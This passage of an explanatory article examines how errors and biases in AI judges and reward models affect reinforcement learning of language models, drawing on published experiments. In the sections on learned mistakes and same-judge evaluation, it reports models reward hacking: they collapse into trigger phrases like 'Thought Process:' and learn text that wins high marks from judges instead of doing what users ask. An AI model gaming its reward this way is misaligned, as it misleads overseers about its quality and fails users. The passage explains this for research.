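Other methods use only comparisons within a prompt. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the judge picks the better of two answers, and training makes it more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, the judge gives each one a reward, and each update makes the answers with high rewards more likely.

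A popular group of reinforcement learning methods, called group-relative, draws several answers to each prompt and works out how each one compares with the rest:

advantage = (answer's reward − mean reward for the prompt) / standard deviation of the rewards for the prompt

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers get rewards of 8, 6, 6 and 4, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the judge gave all four answers ten more points, the advantages would stay the same. Agreement about which prompts are hard therefore doesn't affect training, just as it doesn't affect best-of-n selection.

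If the judge gives all four answers a 6, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, notes that such ties are common even with a perfect checker, for example when a model gets every answer to an easy question right. Judges also create ties. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), language models that rated four answers to the same prompt separately tended to give several of them the same mark.

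Near-ties cause a different problem. Rewards of 6.01, 6, 6 and 5.99 produce the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. A trivial difference, which may be noise, has as much influence as a large one. Some variants of the method leave out the division for reasons like this, which makes the size of the gaps between rewards matter.

### Why random errors mostly slow training down

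Suppose a good answer deserves a reward of 1 and a bad one a reward of 0, and the judge reports the wrong value with probability *e*, whatever the answer. A good answer then earns 1 − *e* on average and a bad one earns *e*. If *r* is the correct reward,

expected reward = e + (1 − 2e) × r

The first term is the same for every answer, so subtracting the prompt's mean removes it:

expected difference from the mean = (1 − 2e) × correct difference from the mean

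At an error rate of 20%, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. At 50% it vanishes, and above 50% it reverses. Random errors shrink a system's lead in a ranking by the same factor, 2*a* − 1, where *a* = 1 − *e*, and in both cases the errors cancel over many prompts.

If the judge passes bad answers at one rate and fails good ones at another, the factor becomes 1 minus the sum of the two rates. The derivation leaves out the division by the standard deviation. It also leaves out clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the model.

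Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error a model can tolerate in its training reward. They trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python problems. The reward depended mainly on how many of three tests a program passed. They reversed every test result for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the prompts, then measured the trained model on 90 other problems with correct tests.

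Without errors, the model reached an average score of 89.0 out of 100, up from about 49 before training. With 20% of the groups reversed, it came within 1 point of that score, and with 30% it lost about 2 points. It did much worse at 40% and above. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 30%, the formula leaves only 40% of the signal, but that was enough for nearly all of the improvement.

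The way the errors fell mattered as well. The table shows the final scores when 10% of the results were wrong.

| Which results were reversed | Final score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.884 |
| All answers to a prompt together | 0.883 |
| One test, for all answers together | 0.881 |
| Whole answers, independently | 0.863 |
| Single test results, independently | 0.852 |

Some of these figures come from only two training runs, but ties may help explain the pattern. If a model gets all eight answers to a prompt right, reversing all eight rewards leaves them tied, so the prompt has no effect on the update. If each reward independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 57% chance that at least one will differ from the rest, and the update will then favour some answers over others even though all eight are right.

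The experiment had easier conditions than real training in one respect, because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so an error on one pass could cancel out on the next. A real judge with a blind spot will probably make the same mistake every time.

### Why the experiments disagree about noise

Other experiments have given very different results. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without reward errors. A Llama model in the same study collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed, which the formula doesn't predict. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses ranging from 0.2 to 30.7 points.

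Part of the difference probably comes from the training set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time, without clipping, and with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Developers often use such a penalty to preserve what the model already knows. Random errors shrink the reward signal but not the penalty, so a 30% error rate shifts the balance between them as much as making the penalty 2.5 times as large. The model then settles closer to where it started, even with more training.

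A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an experiment in which the checker wrongly passed 10% of bad answers and wrongly failed 20% of good ones. The paper's correction is

corrected reward = (reward − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, applied to each reward instead of to a system's flag rate. Models trained with it did nearly as well as those trained on error-free rewards, on average over six mathematics benchmarks. But the errors in this test were random by design. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed, even when it used the true error rates, when the answer key contained wrong answers that the model tended to give.

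A model's improvement after training isn't always evidence that it learned from the reward. The survey describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Under the formula, a model should learn nothing from random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the model had seen the test questions before. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so some of the apparent tolerance for noisy rewards may be specific to that family.

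### When the model learns the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and a judge marks them all correctly except that it passes any answer that opens with a stock phrase. Only 1% of the answers open that way, and half of those are wrong, so the judge is right about 99.5% of answers. But an answer with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.5 on average, so training makes the phrase more common. If every answer eventually opens with it, the judge will pass everything. If the answers are no better than before, its accuracy will then be 50%. The model will also stop learning, because every answer earns the same reward.

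A judge that was right only 65% of the time, but whose errors were random, would have kept 30% of the signal and trained the model to give more correct answers. A judge's bias towards a system stays the same as the evaluator adds prompts to a ranking, but it grows during training because each update makes the model produce more of the answers that the judge gets wrong.

Whether this happens depends on how much extra reward the trick earns and how often the model produces it by chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "python", the trained model got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When the checker rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", the model got stuck at 64.3%. A trigger that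 worked only half the time didn't do this damage, because its advantage over an honest answer was too small.

Real judges also have blind spots like these. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which the survey also covers, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another experiment, five out of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge passed.

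Some consistent errors do little harm. Zhang and colleagues trained a model using programming tests that let some wrong programs through. This inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and the share of wrongly passed programs didn't grow. The model apparently never learned to exploit the faulty tests.

These cases help explain why a judge's accuracy only roughly predicts how training on its verdicts will affect a model. The survey cites one study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse than it was before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. If the errors were random, an accuracy of 81% would leave 62% of the signal, which should be more than enough to improve the model.

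A judge's accuracy can also change during training. In one case, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. At the start of training, 39% of the criteria it newly counted as met were not actually met, and by the end the share was 65%. Measuring the judge's accuracy only before training would not have revealed this change.

Checking the judge against a reliable source during training helps, but Egashira and colleagues found that the checks had to be frequent. With a correct checker on every tenth step, training was delayed rather than permanently stuck at a plateau. Preventing a collapse took a correct checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

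Researchers call this problem over-optimisation or reward hacking, and it predates the current generation of judges. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model in place of people, trained a second to imitate it, and then used the second to supply the reward. As training went on, the second model's scores kept rising while the first model's began to fall. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with newer judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

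### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

A developer would like to choose a judge without training a model with each candidate. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which measures of a reward model predict the result of training. They had nine reward models each score 16 answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer, as the better one, with one picked at random from the ranking, as the worse. They then used DPO to train one copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 blind votes in six days.

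The nine trained models had ratings from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original. People would prefer the highest-rated trained model to the original in about 55% of comparisons.

Frick and colleagues also tested the reward models on 16,038 earlier Arena votes about answers from 20 systems, which let them measure agreement at both levels on the same data. A reward model's accuracy, the share of votes on which it agreed with people, was the best predictor of how well the model it trained would do, with a correlation of up to 0.80. How closely its ranking of the 20 systems matched the human one had almost no relation to the outcome. Accuracy predicted best when each reward model's score depended mainly on its weakest categories of prompt. One explanation is that the model being trained may learn to exploit a weakness in any one category.

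The system-level measure might fail when all the answers come from the same model. A reward model that favours one company's style will rank systems badly, but that bias matters much less in that case. A reward model can also rank systems well because its errors cancel out between them, and still be poor at telling one model's answers apart.

But the result rests on only nine reward models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.96, and a measured correlation of zero is consistent with a true correlation as high as 0.66. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on many categories of prompt, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to chance.

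Among the same nine reward models, those with higher accuracy on a different test, the first RewardBench, tended to produce worse models when used for training. This adds to the doubts that JuStRank raised about using that benchmark to choose a judge for other purposes.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts require a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score about 25%. Across 113 reward models, scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-n selection. They also used 17 reward models for training with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, starting from Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training.

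| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nine related to the trained model | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| A poor one, also related | 42.0 | 56.4 |
| A worse one | 21.9 | 54.2 |
| The worst one | 6.1 | 38.0 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Three built on a different model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The results for the three poor reward models roughly match the (1 − 2*e*) formula. Training with the one that scored close to guessing left the model almost unchanged, and training with the one that scored far below guessing made it much worse. Among reward models that scored above about 50, a higher score made no difference. The second-lowest scorer of the nine related reward models produced the best trained model.

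The three reward models with the highest scores were among the worst for training other models. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has a different training history from Tulu. Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer should copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself. They found similar results when they measured accuracy with other benchmarks.

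Accuracy therefore distinguished between strong reward models in one study but not in the other. The tests differed in how closely they resembled the training. Frick and colleagues took their accuracy figures, most of their training prompts and their final verdicts from Chatbot Arena. Malik and colleagues measured accuracy on one set of tasks and tested the trained model on another. They also reported each model's best result from several points in training, which would hide any later decline, and their nine related reward models had much in common. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, is presented as a better predictor of training results than other benchmarks. Its result also suggests that it matters how closely the test matches the use.

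### Accurate judges that barely separate the answers

A judge can put every pair of answers in the right order and still train a model poorly. Suppose one judge scores two answers 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both judges have the same accuracy, but the first judge's scores are 0.01 from their mean and the second's are 0.4 from theirs. If the training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the first judge pushes the model towards the better answer 40 times more weakly.

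Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of a judge's scores over the answers that the model would write to a prompt, and show that the time needed to improve the model by a given amount is at least

constant / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, the minimum time is ten times as long. Multiplying all the scores by a constant may not be a good remedy. A judge may use most of its scale to separate nonsense from sensible answers, leaving little to distinguish between the sensible answers a competent model writes.

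Variance also depends on the model being trained. A judge that separates a weak model's answers well may give all of a stronger model's answers nearly the same score, so no judge is best for training every model. This might help explain why related reward models did better in the RewardBench 2 experiment, though Malik and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

To check the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They used ArmoRM, one of the reward models in JuStRank, to supply the "true" preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the small model's own answers and answers from other models. A sixth ranked answers in the same order as ArmoRM but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

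| Reward model | Accuracy on the small model's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the small model's answers | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 64% | 76% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| ArmoRM with scores squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| ArmoRM itself | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

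The small model improved much more slowly when trained on the squeezed version than when trained on less accurate reward models. For the first few passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's scores faster than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement, while accuracy on other models' answers had a correlation of −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

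The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a few reward models and one was an artificial case with perfect accuracy and low variance. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy can relate differently to improvement in other sets of reward models. They also found that with inaccurate reward models, the true score stops rising sooner and may later fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true scores to rise as much.

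The compressed scores would probably do less harm in a group-relative method that divides by the standard deviation, because the division spreads them out again. It can't separate exact ties, and it would also magnify any noise in the scores.

The table also shows why the choice of test answers matters. The reward model trained only on other models' answers scores higher than the one trained on the small model's own answers when both are tested on other models' answers (76% vs. 63%). It scores lower (59% vs. 66%) on the small model's answers, which are the ones it would have to judge in training.

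Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whatever its effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that errors should be distinguished by their effect, because some do no harm and some may even help. For example, if a judge ranks two answers in the wrong order but the model would almost never write either one, the judge's accuracy falls without changing what the model learns.

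### When the same judge ranks the result

Developers sometimes use the same judge to supply the training reward and to decide whether the trained model has improved. A higher score then shows only that training raised the score it was meant to raise. If the model has learned to exploit the judge's errors, that will also appear as improvement.

The usual safeguard is to evaluate with a different judge. Liu and colleagues tested how well this works. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge in place of people, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its marks from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges gave a mark immediately, and others reasoned first. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three other models, and gpt-oss-120b marked the results.

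The next table shows how closely each small judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b before training (100 is perfect agreement), alongside the marks gpt-oss-120b gave the trained models at the end.

| Small judge | Agreement | Final marks from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, learned only from gpt-oss-120b's marks | 86.0 | Low |
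| 4B, reasoning, also learned from its reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, also learned from its reasoning | 89.3 | High |

All five small judges gave very high scores to the models they trained, so a developer relying on the training judge would have thought every run had succeeded. Agreement on single answers did not predict which runs gpt-oss-120b would rate highly. Judges with agreement of 85.9 and 86.0 led to opposite results.

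The high marks were misleading too. When Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of a Llama model trained with the 4B judge, they found that the model had stopped doing what users asked and had instead learned to write text that gets a judge to give high marks. They rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to warn against such text, but it still gave the outputs high marks.

A judge from outside the experiment also missed the problem. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same 8-billion-parameter model beat the reference model 89.6% of the time on the creative-writing part of the second version of Arena Hard, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. The prompts and the verdict format differed from those in training, so the model had learned something that works on judges in general. Its win rate was lower on the benchmark's harder prompts, at 39.1%. The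 other two models in the experiment didn't do as well, and Liu and colleagues think this is because they started from different models.

This is a worse failure than system-specific bias on an ordinary leaderboard. A second judge can reveal a bias that only the first one has, but here judges from different developers shared the weakness that training exploited, or at least it carried over from one judge to another.

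The close match between simulated and human rankings in AlpacaFarm supports using judges to compare training methods. But the people there graded models trained on human preferences, so the match doesn't show how they would have rated models trained on simulated preferences. The search system that Clarke's team built around GPT-4o is a more direct test of tuning a system to a judge, even though it involved no training. It ranked far higher with AI labels than with human ones.

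Frick and colleagues tested trained models directly by collecting people's votes on them. They used nine popular reward models with good benchmark results, and each reward model chose the answers that its model learned to prefer. Five of the trained models were rated higher than the original, and the largest gains were too big to be luck. The other four showed no improvement, with ratings 2 to 6 points lower than the original, which is within the margin of error.
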